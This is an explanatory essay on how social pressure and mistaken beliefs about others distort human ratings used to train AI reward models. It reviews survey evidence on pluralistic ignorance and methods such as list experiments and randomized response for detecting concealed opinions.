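Pooling ratings from different workplaces causes another problem. Suppose half the annotators in the example work under the first row's conditions and half under the second's. Their ratings split evenly overall, so the reward model scores A and B the same, although every annotator privately leans towards B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's feedback but never reaches the reward model. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled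 comparisons ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences to influence the model, which resembles strategic voting more than preference falsification.

Agreement between annotators is also a weak check. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. In the example, two randomly chosen annotators would agree 61 per cent of the time, both when nobody can trace their ratings and when they are mistaken about their colleagues' views. Once they know what their colleagues really think and conform to it, agreement rises to 90 per cent. A developer who saw only that rise might conclude that the annotators had become more reliable.

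Varying λ at random would separate the two parts. Suppose a developer randomly assigns some annotators to a system that makes ratings harder to trace, lowering λ from 4 to 1. If they still believe that 75 per cent of others favour A, they will choose A 38 per cent of the time, a lead of −0.5. Lowering λ by 3 has reduced the lead by 1.5, so s is 0.5. Extending the line to λ = 0 gives the private preference, −1.

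The assignment has to be random because annotators who chose more privacy might hold different opinions from the rest. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe a similar problem when users write their own prompts. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics and to like technical answers, so their ratings partly reflect who asked the question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions to make up for the limits of passively collected data.

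In a real experiment, the developer would know only that tracing had become harder, not that λ had fallen from 4 to 1. If support for A fell, the developer could conclude that the pressure had favoured A and that the private preference was −0.5 or further towards B. Finding the exact value would require people who felt sure that nobody could trace them. The method also assumes that privacy doesn't affect anything else, such as how carefully people read.

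Ratings alone are not enough to determine a person's private preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goals, given a suitable account of how the person turns goals into actions. Someone who always picks A might want A and choose well, or want B and choose as badly as possible. Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second account, because it is about as simple as the first. To infer private preferences from ratings, a developer therefore has to assume that people come closer to stating what they want when nobody can reward or punish them for it.

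A developer could also fit a statistical model with separate parameters for each annotator. This would reveal that one annotator was more cautious than her colleagues, but a bias they all shared would still look like a difference in the quality of the answers. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that such extensions are available but argues that developers must also check whether a rating reflects a preference at all. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot. In those cases there may be no stable preference to recover, even from a private rating.

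### How much pressure anonymous annotators face

These results follow mathematically from the formulas, but the added term for social pressure on annotators is conjecture, and the numbers are invented. Pressure might not simply add to private value, and reputation may not rise linearly with p. The most doubtful number is λ, which could be far below 4.

Paid annotators may feel little pressure to misreport their preferences, because they are mostly strangers to one another and nobody they know is likely to learn which answer they preferred. This is probably true for much of the work, since choosing the clearer of two summaries does little for anyone's reputation. If λ were 0.4, the annotators in the example would choose A 31 per cent of the time instead of 27, and the reward model would still rank the answers correctly. A small λ matters more when annotators are almost indifferent. With d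 = −0.1 and the same mistaken belief about others, a λ of 0.4 would raise A's share from 48 to 52 per cent and reverse the ranking.

An annotator may care most about what her employer thinks, and employers can often trace ratings to the people who gave them. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers worried about their approval rates because employers often hire only people with very high rates, and rejected work is unpaid. Each response also includes a worker ID, and a simple online search for it can reveal the worker's name.

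About 17 per cent of the workers surveyed said they would answer a question untruthfully if they feared that someone would use the answer against them. This is only indirect evidence, since it concerned personal questions, such as age or gender, and not ratings of AI answers. Another 51 per cent said they knew about the worker IDs but that this had not changed their behaviour. *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) cautions that some workers may have shaped their answers to its own survey to meet the researchers' expectations and protect future work, but it did not test this.

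Quality control might add to the pressure. Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, tested four kinds of warning meant to make people pay attention to an online survey. Three of them increased attention, but they also found some evidence that warnings made answers more socially desirable. If annotators react the same way, a developer who tries to reduce careless ratings could make the remaining ones less candid.

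Annotators' desire to protect their self-image may also bias anonymous ratings, but this isn't preference falsification, because it would affect their answers even if λ were zero. A developer could measure the effect of observability by giving some annotators credible anonymity and others none, then comparing their answers to prompts on which people might fear giving the wrong answer.

Even if λ were zero for every annotator, a model could still learn insincere views from its pretraining text. Many of the people who wrote that text signed their names to it, and developers usually build the reward model from a language model that has already learned from their writing.

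## Surveys that compare people's own views with their guesses about others

In the worked example, annotators' mistaken belief about their colleagues led the reward model to rank two answers wrongly. Researchers have looked for such mistakes in real groups, from Princeton undergraduates to the populations of 125 countries, and they usually report large ones. It is less clear how much of what they measure is a mistake about other people and how much comes from the way surveys work.

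### Two questions and a subtraction

The usual design needs only two questions, one asking what respondents think and one asking what they think the others think. Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?*, a website about surveys the college's psychology students have run for many years, counts a group as pluralistically ignorant if the average answers to the two questions differ significantly.

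"Significantly" is used here in the statistical sense, meaning that chance variation in who answered would rarely produce so large a difference. In a sample of several thousand people, a gap too small to matter can pass this test, so the size of the gap is more informative than whether it passes.

The best-known modern example is research on drinking at Princeton, published in 1993 by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that rebuilds classic studies to test whether AI can stand in for human participants, summarises the design. In the first study, 132 students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they felt with campus drinking and how comfortable the average student felt. Their mean rating was 5.3 for themselves and just above 7 for the average student, according to the magazine Nautilus. In the second study, with 242 students, Prentice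 and Miller varied the order of the questions in case answering one affected the answer to the other, and found the same pattern. A later study asked 94 students about a campus ban on beer kegs. Students who felt that their views on the ban differed from their peers' were less willing to act on those views and felt more alienated from the university.

In 1975 the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman reported that white Americans misjudged other white Americans' views on racial segregation. Miller recounts in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* that many no longer supported segregation but went along with it because they believed most of their white peers still supported it. Miller describes this as a lag, in which people's beliefs about what others in their society think fall behind changes in those views. Consistent with this idea, a 2020 Swiss study found pluralistic ignorance about parenting by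 female couples, a new controversy, but not about working mothers, an old one.

### Climate opinion in 125 countries

Several of the largest surveys of this kind are about climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to estimate how many Americans supported four climate policies and how many were at least somewhat worried about climate change. They compared these estimates with the actual figures from polls that Yale researchers had run in the same year through the same survey company.

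| Opinion | Americans who hold it | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Build wind and solar power on public land | 80 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Tax fossil fuel companies' carbon and cut other taxes | 67 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Pass a Green New Deal | 66 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Make all electricity renewable by 2035 | 66 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Worry at least somewhat about the climate | 66 per cent | 43 per cent |

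Between 79 and 88 per cent of respondents guessed too low, depending on the question. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but Democrats also thought each of these majorities was a minority. The average guess about national support for the carbon tax and for building on public land was lower than actual support among Republicans alone. Education made almost no difference. People with doctorates were off by 27 points, and people who had never finished school were off by 28.

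The policy questions used Yale's exact wording. Sparkman and colleagues argue that if this wording made the policies sound attractive, it would have raised people's guesses about others' support as well as their own support. That holds only if people realise how strongly attractive wording affects others. For the question about worry, Yale had asked about "global warming" and the new survey asked about "climate change". Another poll from early 2021 that asked about climate change found 72 per cent concerned, so the difference in wording probably made the gap between actual and guessed worry look smaller than it was.

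In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. They also asked them to guess how many of 100 other respondents in the same country would. Sixty-nine per cent said they would, but the average guess was 43. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries, although in one the difference was small enough to be chance.

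Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, found smaller gaps when they asked about beliefs instead of policies or money. Their 3,653 respondents in 11 countries estimated other people's views by dividing 100 per cent among five positions, from "mainly human-caused" to "not happening" and "don't know". On average, they underestimated the share of people who think humans are at least partly responsible, by amounts ranging from 7.5 points in Indonesia, where fewer than half the respondents guessed too low, to 20.8 in Brazil.

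Errors also occur within a political camp. *Central and Peripheral People in a Social Representation Network*, published in December 2025, compared 1,000 Republicans' support for five climate policies with their guesses about other Republicans' support. The guesses were too low for four policies but about right for a tax on carbon dioxide. That tax was one of the policies for which Americans had misjudged nationwide support by 30 points.

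Such errors are common well beyond climate. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, collected 81 papers that had asked people about other people's opinions, behaviour or circumstances, covering 434 beliefs and more than a million observations. Bursztyn and Yang counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even by this fairly generous standard, only a fifth of the beliefs were correct for more than half of respondents.

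People also often erred in the same direction. For almost half the beliefs, those who erred on one side of the truth outnumbered those who erred on the other by at least two and a half to one. In the United States, for example, eleven people overestimated the number of immigrants for every one who underestimated it.

Bursztyn and Yang did not choose papers because they found errors, but they acknowledge that journals may have, since accurate guesses make less interesting articles. Miller thinks people are generally very good at estimating how common beliefs and habits are, and that pluralistic ignorance attracts attention because it is an exception. The 81 papers are not enough to test this view, since nobody knows how many topics researchers ignored because people judged them correctly.

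### Loud minorities and convincing actors

Miller gives several examples of large groups that misjudged themselves because their most visible members were unusual. A 1972 study of Vassar College, which then had a strongly liberal ethos, found that students thought their peers were more liberal than they were themselves. The author attributed this to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and staff. In a vegetarian dormitory that another researcher studied, one very visible vegan helped give residents an exaggerated idea of how strict everyone else wanted to be.

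News coverage could do the same to a whole country. In *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated populations in which two thirds of people support a policy. Each simulated person estimates support from their own opinion and those of their contacts. If people mostly know others who agree with them, opponents underestimate support, as in the American survey, but supporters overestimate it. In the model, supporters underestimate support only if they mix disproportionately with opponents, which is implausible.

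They then gave opponents of the policy some of the best-connected positions in the network, as a slanted press might. Both sides now underestimated support for the policy, opponents more so. Moving fewer than 10 per cent of the positions was enough to produce this effect.

A loud minority could therefore explain the American figures, but there is no good evidence that it does. Landgren and some of the same colleagues had also studied American television, and found that some channels covered climate policy overwhelmingly favourably and others overwhelmingly critically, with no clear tilt towards the critics overall. In Sparkman and colleagues' survey, regular users of every kind of news outlet, from public radio to Fox News, guessed 25 to 30 points too low. Newspapers or social media may be more slanted than television, but nobody has shown that they are slanted enough to explain guesses that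 low.

In a small group people can see everyone, so they must misjudge each other for some other reason. The psychologists Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland studied this in 1987 with participants who were confused by an assignment and could have asked the experimenter to explain it. Some admitted that they had not asked because they were afraid of embarrassing themselves, but they thought the others had not asked because they understood.

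This is odd, because each participant knew from experience that a person could be confused and say nothing. Miller gives two explanations. One is the *illusion of transparency*, in which people overestimate how much their feelings show. In a 1998 study, people who tried to hide their disgust at a foul-tasting drink hid it better than they thought. The silent student in the lecture may likewise think that his confusion shows, and so be more inclined to believe that the calm-looking students around him understand.

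The other explanation applies even to people who know they look as calm as everyone else. People feel their own fear of embarrassment directly but have to infer it in others, so they may conclude they are unusually prone to it. They then assume that others are silent because they understand, even though they themselves are silent out of fear.

This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a woman hears a sexist joke at work and smiles thinly, meaning to show disapproval without making a scene. She thinks her disapproval is obvious, but her colleagues just see a smile. When they smile thinly too, she assumes they are amused.

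Meeting more people should correct an unrepresentative impression, but it may not help if those people are also pretending. One process can also lead to the other, as when a loud minority persuades members of the majority that they are outnumbered, and they keep quiet or pretend to agree, which misleads anyone watching. Researchers cannot tell the two processes apart from survey results, because both produce the same two averages. The Princeton students, for example, may have noticed mainly the heaviest drinkers, or they may have watched reluctant drinkers pretend to enjoy themselves.

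Experiments like Miller and McFarland's could separate them but are rare. Miller says researchers have mostly found pluralistic ignorance by accident and have seldom predicted where it would occur.

### People who flatter themselves

The "actual" figure in these comparisons also comes from a survey, and people may have answered it dishonestly. Bursztyn and Yang warn that on stigmatized subjects, what people say about others may be closer to the truth than what they say about themselves.

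The average guess in the Gallup poll would be exactly right if only 43 per cent of people were truly willing to give up 1 per cent of their income. In that case, another 26 per cent would have said yes without meaning it, which is 38 per cent of everyone who said yes. For the guesses in the American survey to be right, between 34 and 46 per cent of the people who expressed support or worry would have to be insincere. It seems unlikely that so many would misreport their views on solar farms. Some exaggeration in the Gallup poll would not be surprising, though, because it is easy to say yes to a monthly payment that nobody will collect.

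People can also sincerely overrate themselves, and anonymity does not prevent this. Psychologists use the term *false uniqueness* for the tendency to think oneself better than the average person at admired things, such as driving or being honest.

Attitudes to diversity show why the subject of a survey matters. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) describe support for diversity and inclusion in the United States as more widespread than people think. PsyPost reports that participants in the same research also overestimated how many Americans agree with statements against diversity. The results would look the same if people overstated their own tolerance but judged others accurately. Support may still be as common as the answers suggest, but the gap between people's own answers and their guesses about others is weak evidence for it on its own.

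The direction of the error sometimes helps show whether students misreported their own views. If the Vassar students had adjusted their answers to fit in on campus, they would have claimed to be at least as liberal as they thought their peers were, yet they described themselves as less liberal. The Princeton result is harder to interpret. Students might have exaggerated their comfort with drinking to impress their friends, or understated it to seem responsible to a researcher. Understating it would create the gap Prentice and Miller found.

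Researchers can also check answers against behaviour by comparing people's stated willingness to pay for climate action with their actual donations, as the climate news outlet Drilled describes. In one American sample, people who said they would give up 1 per cent of their income gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than people who said they would not. The answers were therefore related to behaviour, but the comparison does not show that 69 per cent of people would really make the monthly payment, since the more generous group could include many who never would.

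An online survey of Americans, with no interviewer listening, found about the same willingness to pay as Gallup's telephone interviews. This is the best evidence that people were not just trying to please an interviewer, but it comes from one rich country. The gap between people's own answers and their guesses about others was wider in poorer countries, where Gallup more often interviewed people face to face. This would be expected if people gave more generous answers in person, though poor countries differ from rich ones in many other ways.

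A low response rate could also inflate the actual figure if public-spirited people are more willing to be interviewed. In the typical country that Gallup surveyed by telephone, only 9 per cent of the people it tried to reach took part, compared with 65 per cent in the typical country surveyed face to face. But the gap between the actual and guessed figures was wider in the poorer countries, where face-to-face interviews were common, so refusals are probably not its main cause.

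Results on other subjects are mixed. Bursztyn and Yang cite studies of protest in Hong Kong and of attitudes to women's employment in Saudi Arabia that checked for flattering answers and found that they were not a major problem. Research on social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic found that they did matter. A developer who asked annotators for their own opinions and their guesses about their colleagues' would need to check for flattering answers on the particular subject.

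### Guesses that drift towards the middle

Even if everyone reports their own views honestly, the gap between those views and their guesses about others can come from the way people handle percentages. They tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. Someone who has no idea how many Americans support a policy may guess 50 per cent, and if the truth is 80, that guess looks like pessimism about other people. Guesses in the survey by Sparkman and colleagues clustered around 50 per cent, and also around 25.

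*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* asked people about the meanings of words, a subject on which hardly anyone has a reason to hide their opinion. They guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of whether the actual share was zero or 80 per cent. Where it was 80 per cent, this guess would underestimate agreement and so look like pluralistic ignorance.

Some of the errors in the 11-country survey seem to come from people spreading their guesses too evenly across the options. In every country, people overestimated the share who think the climate is not changing by 6 to 11 percentage points. Only 2 to 5 per cent hold that view, while an even split among the five positions would give it 20 per cent.

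Respondents in China misjudged which of two views was more common. There, 23 per cent of people think climate change is mainly human-caused and 64 per cent think it is partly human-caused, but respondents guessed about 40 and 35 per cent. Pulling guesses towards a common middle value would not by itself explain this mistake, because it would make the two groups look closer in size but leave the larger one looking larger.

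Landgren and colleagues use a formula for this drift that makes it possible to estimate how much it could explain. It works with log-odds, L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50 per cent:

L(guess) = γ L(share observed) + (1 − γ) L(share expected beforehand)

The weight γ is 1 if people rely entirely on what they observe and close to 0 if they rely almost entirely on what they expected. Suppose γ is one half and 67 per cent of a person's acquaintances support a carbon tax, the same share as in the population. If she had expected an even split, she will guess 59 per cent, which is 8 points too low. The average American's guess was 30 points too low.

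Drift towards 50 per cent cannot take a guess below 50. To arrive at 37 per cent, she would have had to expect only about 15 per cent support before she looked around. That expectation would itself be a serious misjudgement of other Americans, and the formula does not explain where it came from. Landgren and colleagues point out that inferring the expectation from the gap and then using it to explain the gap would be circular.

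Bursztyn and Yang's synthesis also counts against drift towards the middle as a general explanation for wrong guesses. If people just hedged towards the middle, their guesses would be most accurate when the truth lay there, but they weren't. Errors were about as large in studies that paid people for accurate guesses, so carelessness is probably not the main cause.

Psychologists still disagree about how much drift matters. In 2025 Guay and colleagues argued that it explains why people overestimate the size of minority groups. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply with experiments in which they and their colleagues showed people a series of faces. When 45 per cent of the faces were Black, participants guessed that more than half were. If people expect a minority to be less than half the population, drift towards that expectation could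 not have produced that guess. Kardosh and Sklar think that members of a minority stand out and stay in memory, though they accept that drift also contributes. The experiments did not test judgements about opinions, but if the same is true of opinions, a person could meet a representative sample of his neighbours and still remember too many dissenters.

The American climate gap is probably too large for drift or flattering answers to explain fully. But even if people really do misjudge what others think, that does not show that anyone is hiding an opinion. A woman who would tell anyone she supports a carbon tax, but has never been asked, adds as much to the gap as one who keeps quiet for fear of her neighbours.

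## Survey methods that conceal each person's answer

To learn whether people are hiding an opinion, researchers need to let them express it without revealing who holds it. Several survey methods make each person's answer ambiguous but still let researchers estimate how common the opinion is in the whole group. These methods have produced estimates of hidden opinion ranging from zero to more than 30 percentage points, though some of the largest may result from flaws in the methods.

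### Counting statements

In a *list experiment*, people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Suppose the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.75. The groups differ only by chance and in the list they saw, so the researchers attribute the extra 0.65 to the sensitive statement and estimate that 65 per cent of people agree with it. If 80 per cent say they agree when asked directly, that is 15 points higher than the list estimate.

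This calculation assumes that people count the sensitive statement honestly and that its presence does not change how they count the others. Someone who agrees with all five statements, or with none, reveals her view of the sensitive one. Researchers call these problems *ceiling effects* and *floor effects*, and try to choose a set of harmless statements that few people would accept or reject in full.

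*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after Kenya's 2007 election. The list experiment and the direct question gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a party or politician, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money. People seem to have been willing to admit that they took money, but not that it influenced their vote.

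This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and counts with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 0.045. The 95 per cent margin is twice that, or about 9 points either way. The true figure in the example could therefore easily be 56 or 74 per cent, and the gap could be 6 or 24 points. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin of less than 2 points.

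Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. A direct question can therefore give a more accurate estimate even if some people answer it dishonestly. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 people is likely to be more accurate only if dishonest answers shift the direct estimate by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points.

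### Answering by the roll of a die

*Randomized response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides answers behind chance. In one common version, each respondent rolls a die that nobody else can see. She must say "no" if it shows 1 and "yes" if it shows 6, and otherwise she answers truthfully. Suppose 60 per cent of people say "yes". If π is the share who really hold the view, then:

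0.60 = 1/6 + (4/6)π, so π = 0.65

With 2,000 people the margin is about 3 points, much smaller than for the list. But the method only partly protects respondents. In this example, 90 per cent of the people who say "yes" really hold the view, compared with 27 per cent of those who say "no". A nervous respondent who rolls a 6 may refuse to say "yes", because anyone listening will hear the word and not see the die. If many people do this, the estimate will be too low.

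### Paying for honest answers

The behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec proposed a different approach in 2004, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Respondents answer a question and also predict what share of people will give each answer. They then receive a score, which researchers can turn into a payment:

score = ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

Here k is the answer the person gave, x_j is the share of respondents who gave answer j, and y_j is the share she predicted. ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for her answer, and α is a positive number that sets how much accurate predictions count. The first part of the score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

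Suppose 65 per cent of people hold a view and everyone answers honestly. Those who hold it predict that 60 per cent of people will say "yes", and the rest predict 40 per cent. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is about 52 per cent, so a "yes" answer scores ln(0.65/0.52), or about 0.22. "No" is less common than predicted, so it scores about −0.28.

People do not know the result in advance, but Prelec argued that honesty is still their best strategy. A person's own opinion is some evidence about what others think, so people who hold a view should give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who reject it. They therefore expect the average prediction to underestimate how many people share their answer, whatever it is.

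The proof assumes a large number of respondents who start with the same beliefs about the population and update them rationally based on their own opinions. It also assumes that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it, that respondents care only about their expected score, and that they expect everyone else to be honest. The last two assumptions are doubtful where people are falsifying their preferences. The scoring rule doesn't hide anyone's answer, so someone who fears losing her job is unlikely to answer honestly for a small payment. If she expects others to conceal their views, the proof no longer shows that honesty is her best response.

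### Support for Putin

In January 2015, 86 per cent of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent polling organisation, that they supported Vladimir Putin's activities. In *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used list experiments to check whether they meant it. Respondents saw the names of three other politicians, with or without Putin's, and reported only how many they supported. In one experiment, the average was 1.92 when the list included Putin and 1.11 when it didn't, which gives an estimate of 81 per cent support for him. Three more experiments that winter gave 79 or 80 per cent, each with a margin of about 10 points either way.

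Floor effects could have made these estimates too high. Many Russians support no politician, and a person who says she supports nobody on a list that includes Putin reveals that she does not support him. To be safe, she might say she supports one. In a 2015 memo, also titled *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues worked out the extreme case, in which everyone who said one supported nobody on the list. Putin's support in January would then have been 44 to 47 per cent. They thought this implausible, since it would mean that no one supported Putin and nobody else on the list.

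People may also count fewer items as a list gets longer, which researchers call *artificial deflation*. For example, a popular name might make the others look worse by comparison. This would make Putin's support look too low. To check, Frye and colleagues ran a *placebo* experiment, a list experiment on a topic people have little reason to lie about, in this case support for the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro. When asked directly, 60 per cent of Russians said they supported him, but the list estimate was 51 per cent, a gap as large as any found for Putin. A list of personal characteristics that included being over 55 showed no such gap, so the problem may be worse with lists of politicians.

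The researchers repeated the experiments several years later and reported much larger gaps (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*). Their placebos now also included Leonid Brezhnev, a Soviet leader who died in 1982, and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as a Communist. They also asked about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny soon after his arrest.

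| Politician and date | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, June 2021 | 69 per cent | 46 and 48 per cent |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Navalny, February 2021 | 20 per cent | 15 and 21 per cent |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84 per cent | 55 and 63 per cent |
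| Castro, June 2022 | 54 per cent | 23 and 40 per cent |

Frye and colleagues think it more likely that the lists understated support for Putin and that he was about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some falsification. On their own, the Putin results would suggest that at least a fifth of Russians were pretending to support him, but the lists also lowered support for Castro, whom few Russians can have felt much pressure to praise. If the lists understated support for every politician equally, Navalny was much more popular than people admitted.

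Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's gives a rough correction for deflation, assuming deflation was the same for both men. In June 2022, with lists of politicians, Putin's gap was 21 points and Castro's was 14, which leaves 7 points of possible falsification. With lists of everyday statements, Castro's gap was 2 points larger than Putin's. Both differences have margins of error of more than 10 points, so they are compatible with no falsification or with quite a lot.

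### Support for the Chinese Communist Party

Researchers have found larger gaps in China. For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran two online surveys in 2020 with about 2,000 people each, using quotas to match the census. About 94 per cent of people said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but list experiments put the figure between 65 and 70 per cent. Between 85 and 89 per cent agreed directly that China's system of government was better than any other, compared with just over 50 per cent in the list experiments. The article gives the average gap as 28.5 points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion.

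Carter and colleagues treat their list estimates as upper bounds, because people who feared online surveillance might have falsified even their counts. Artificial deflation would instead make the Party look less popular than it is. Their main text reports no placebo experiment that could measure this deflation. Deflation as severe as in the Castro lists could account for much of the Chinese gap, but the Castro lists were used in face-to-face interviews. Frye and colleagues cite an online study in Russia that found list estimates were too high rather than too low.

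Carter and colleagues also report that fear of repression keeps nearly 40 per cent of people from protesting according to list experiments, compared with 8 per cent when people were asked directly. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 8 per cent is a share of those who said they would not protest, who made up about two thirds of the sample. Those respondents also had to choose between fear and support for government policies as their reason, while the list experiments tested each reason separately, so a person could agree with both.

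Other list experiments in China have found less falsification. Carter and colleagues cite one that found none and another that found 5 to 14 points. They argue that the first gave people too little privacy, because it used statements that others could check, such as attending a sports match once a week. Interviewers have also reported that some people count the items on their fingers. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers when told that a survey was affiliated with the Communist Party. This is some evidence that fear was not shaping their answers, unless respondents already assumed that the Party could see their answers to any survey.

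Jiang and Yang (2016), in *Lying or Believing?*, compared answers to direct and indirect questions before and after a political purge, instead of using a list. In September 2006, the Chinese Communist Party abruptly dismissed its Shanghai secretary, Chen Liangyu, and accused him of corruption. Many people in the city liked Chen, and foreign media described his fall as part of a power struggle. A national survey was under way, and its interviewers spoke to 119 people in Shanghai before the announcement and 281 afterwards.

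After the purge, people in Shanghai became more likely, relative to the rest of the country, to agree with statements such as "Following the government can never be wrong". An index of such answers rose by about a third of a standard deviation. But reported happiness fell by about half a standard deviation, and people became more likely to say that courts always side with the government in major cases. Jiang and Yang conclude that many people hid their disapproval of the purge. As further evidence, they found that older interviewers heard more support for the government than the other factors in their model predicted, but only after the purge. People could more easily mistake these interviewers for officials.

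The rise in professed loyalty is good evidence that people adjusted their answers to the political situation. The evidence that their private support fell is weaker, because none of the indirect questions measured it directly. A person could believe that Chen was corrupt and still find the news depressing.

### Private opinion in the United States

The *Social Pressure Index* (2024), from the think tank Populace, is the largest recent American study. It compares direct answers with list estimates on 64 statements, using a survey of 19,879 people that the polling company YouGov conducted in May and June 2024. Thirty-seven per cent said publicly that American society was mostly fair, but only 7 per cent agreed privately. For trust in the government to tell the truth, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent. Public and private answers differed little on other statements, such as that the country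 was headed in the wrong direction, where the figures were 65 and 69 per cent.

Deflation could explain why private trust looks so low, but it cannot have affected all the lists equally, because private agreement with some statements was higher than public agreement. For example, 75 per cent privately agreed that people should make decisions for themselves instead of having experts make them, compared with 67 per cent publicly. Populace also reports many differences between social groups, such as a 31-point gap in trust in government among people who earn more than $150,000. These figures need caution because list experiments are especially imprecise for small groups. Blair and colleagues calculate that even with 2,000 respondents, a standard list experiment is unlikely to detect a difference between two groups' views unless it exceeds 20 points.

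Axios' *America's secret opinions* (2024) notes that the results do not have the same margins of error as ordinary polls. Populace's founder, Todd Rose, told the journalist David Weigel that its research had predicted Donald Trump's 2024 share of the popular vote to within half a point, six months before the election. Such accuracy would be partly luck, because even if all 19,879 people had taken part in the same list experiment, its margin of error would have been nearly 3 points either way.

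In Weigel (2025), *Todd Rose knows your private opinions*, Rose describes a second survey, of about 3,000 people. Forty-seven per cent said publicly that they supported DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, but only 37 per cent did so privately. Populace has a stake in the results, since its mission includes correcting what Rose calls "collective illusions", the subject of a book he wrote.

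### How large the gaps usually are

Blair and colleagues combined 264 list experiments conducted up to 2017 and subtracted each list estimate from the corresponding direct-question estimate. A positive difference means that more people claimed the attitude or behaviour openly than the list estimate indicates.

| Subject | What researchers expected | Average difference in points | 95 per cent interval |
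|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstatement | +14 | 7 to 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Understatement | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling one's vote | Understatement | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Voting in an election | Overstatement | +7 | −1 to 14 |
| Racial prejudice | Understatement | +4 | −2 to 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Understatement | −1 | −7 to 4 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Understatement | −1 | −8 to 6 |

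Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport their views only if four conditions hold. They must have an audience in mind, which may be themselves, and think that this audience could learn or guess their answer, that it prefers a particular answer, and that giving a different one would have bad consequences for them. These conditions help explain why people in dictatorships would hide more than people answering an American survey about race. The audience can also vary within a country. Racist opinions may be embarrassing in one circle and a source of pride in another, so average misreporting near zero could include people who misreport in opposite directions.

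The small averages do not show that people were candid, because Blair and colleagues say that in most cases they can rule out an average bias of 10 or 15 points, but not a smaller one. Lists also cannot reveal opinions that people hide from themselves. The large averages are uncertain too, because deflation lowers list estimates, which makes overstatement look bigger and understatement look smaller. Across all 264 experiments, the average estimated bias was 12 points where researchers expected overstatement but only 3.5 where they expected understatement. If deflation had lowered every list estimate by about 4 points, both true averages would be around 8 points.

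That calculation is only illustrative, since the two sets of experiments covered different subjects. But the same 4 points of deflation would explain why people appeared to exaggerate their racial prejudice. Blair and colleagues report that 160 of the 166 experiments they could check passed a statistical test of whether the list itself changes how people count. But the test may not be sensitive enough, since Frye and colleagues found few problems with their own lists until they ran placebos.

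People in dictatorships probably overstate their support for the regime, by an amount that varies greatly between countries and between surveys. A gap of 20 or 30 points from a list experiment without a placebo is weak evidence that 20 or 30 percent of people are pretending.

### Using these methods to collect AI feedback

An annotator meets all four of Blair and colleagues' conditions if she thinks her client can trace her ratings, prefers certain answers and might reject her work. A developer could use a list experiment to estimate how many annotators change their ratings for this reason. It could ask 2,000 annotators how many items on a list they had done in the past month, and show half of them an extra item, such as marking down an answer they liked because they thought the client would dislike it. The estimate would have a margin of about 9 percentage points, and a placebo list would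 help show whether it is reliable.

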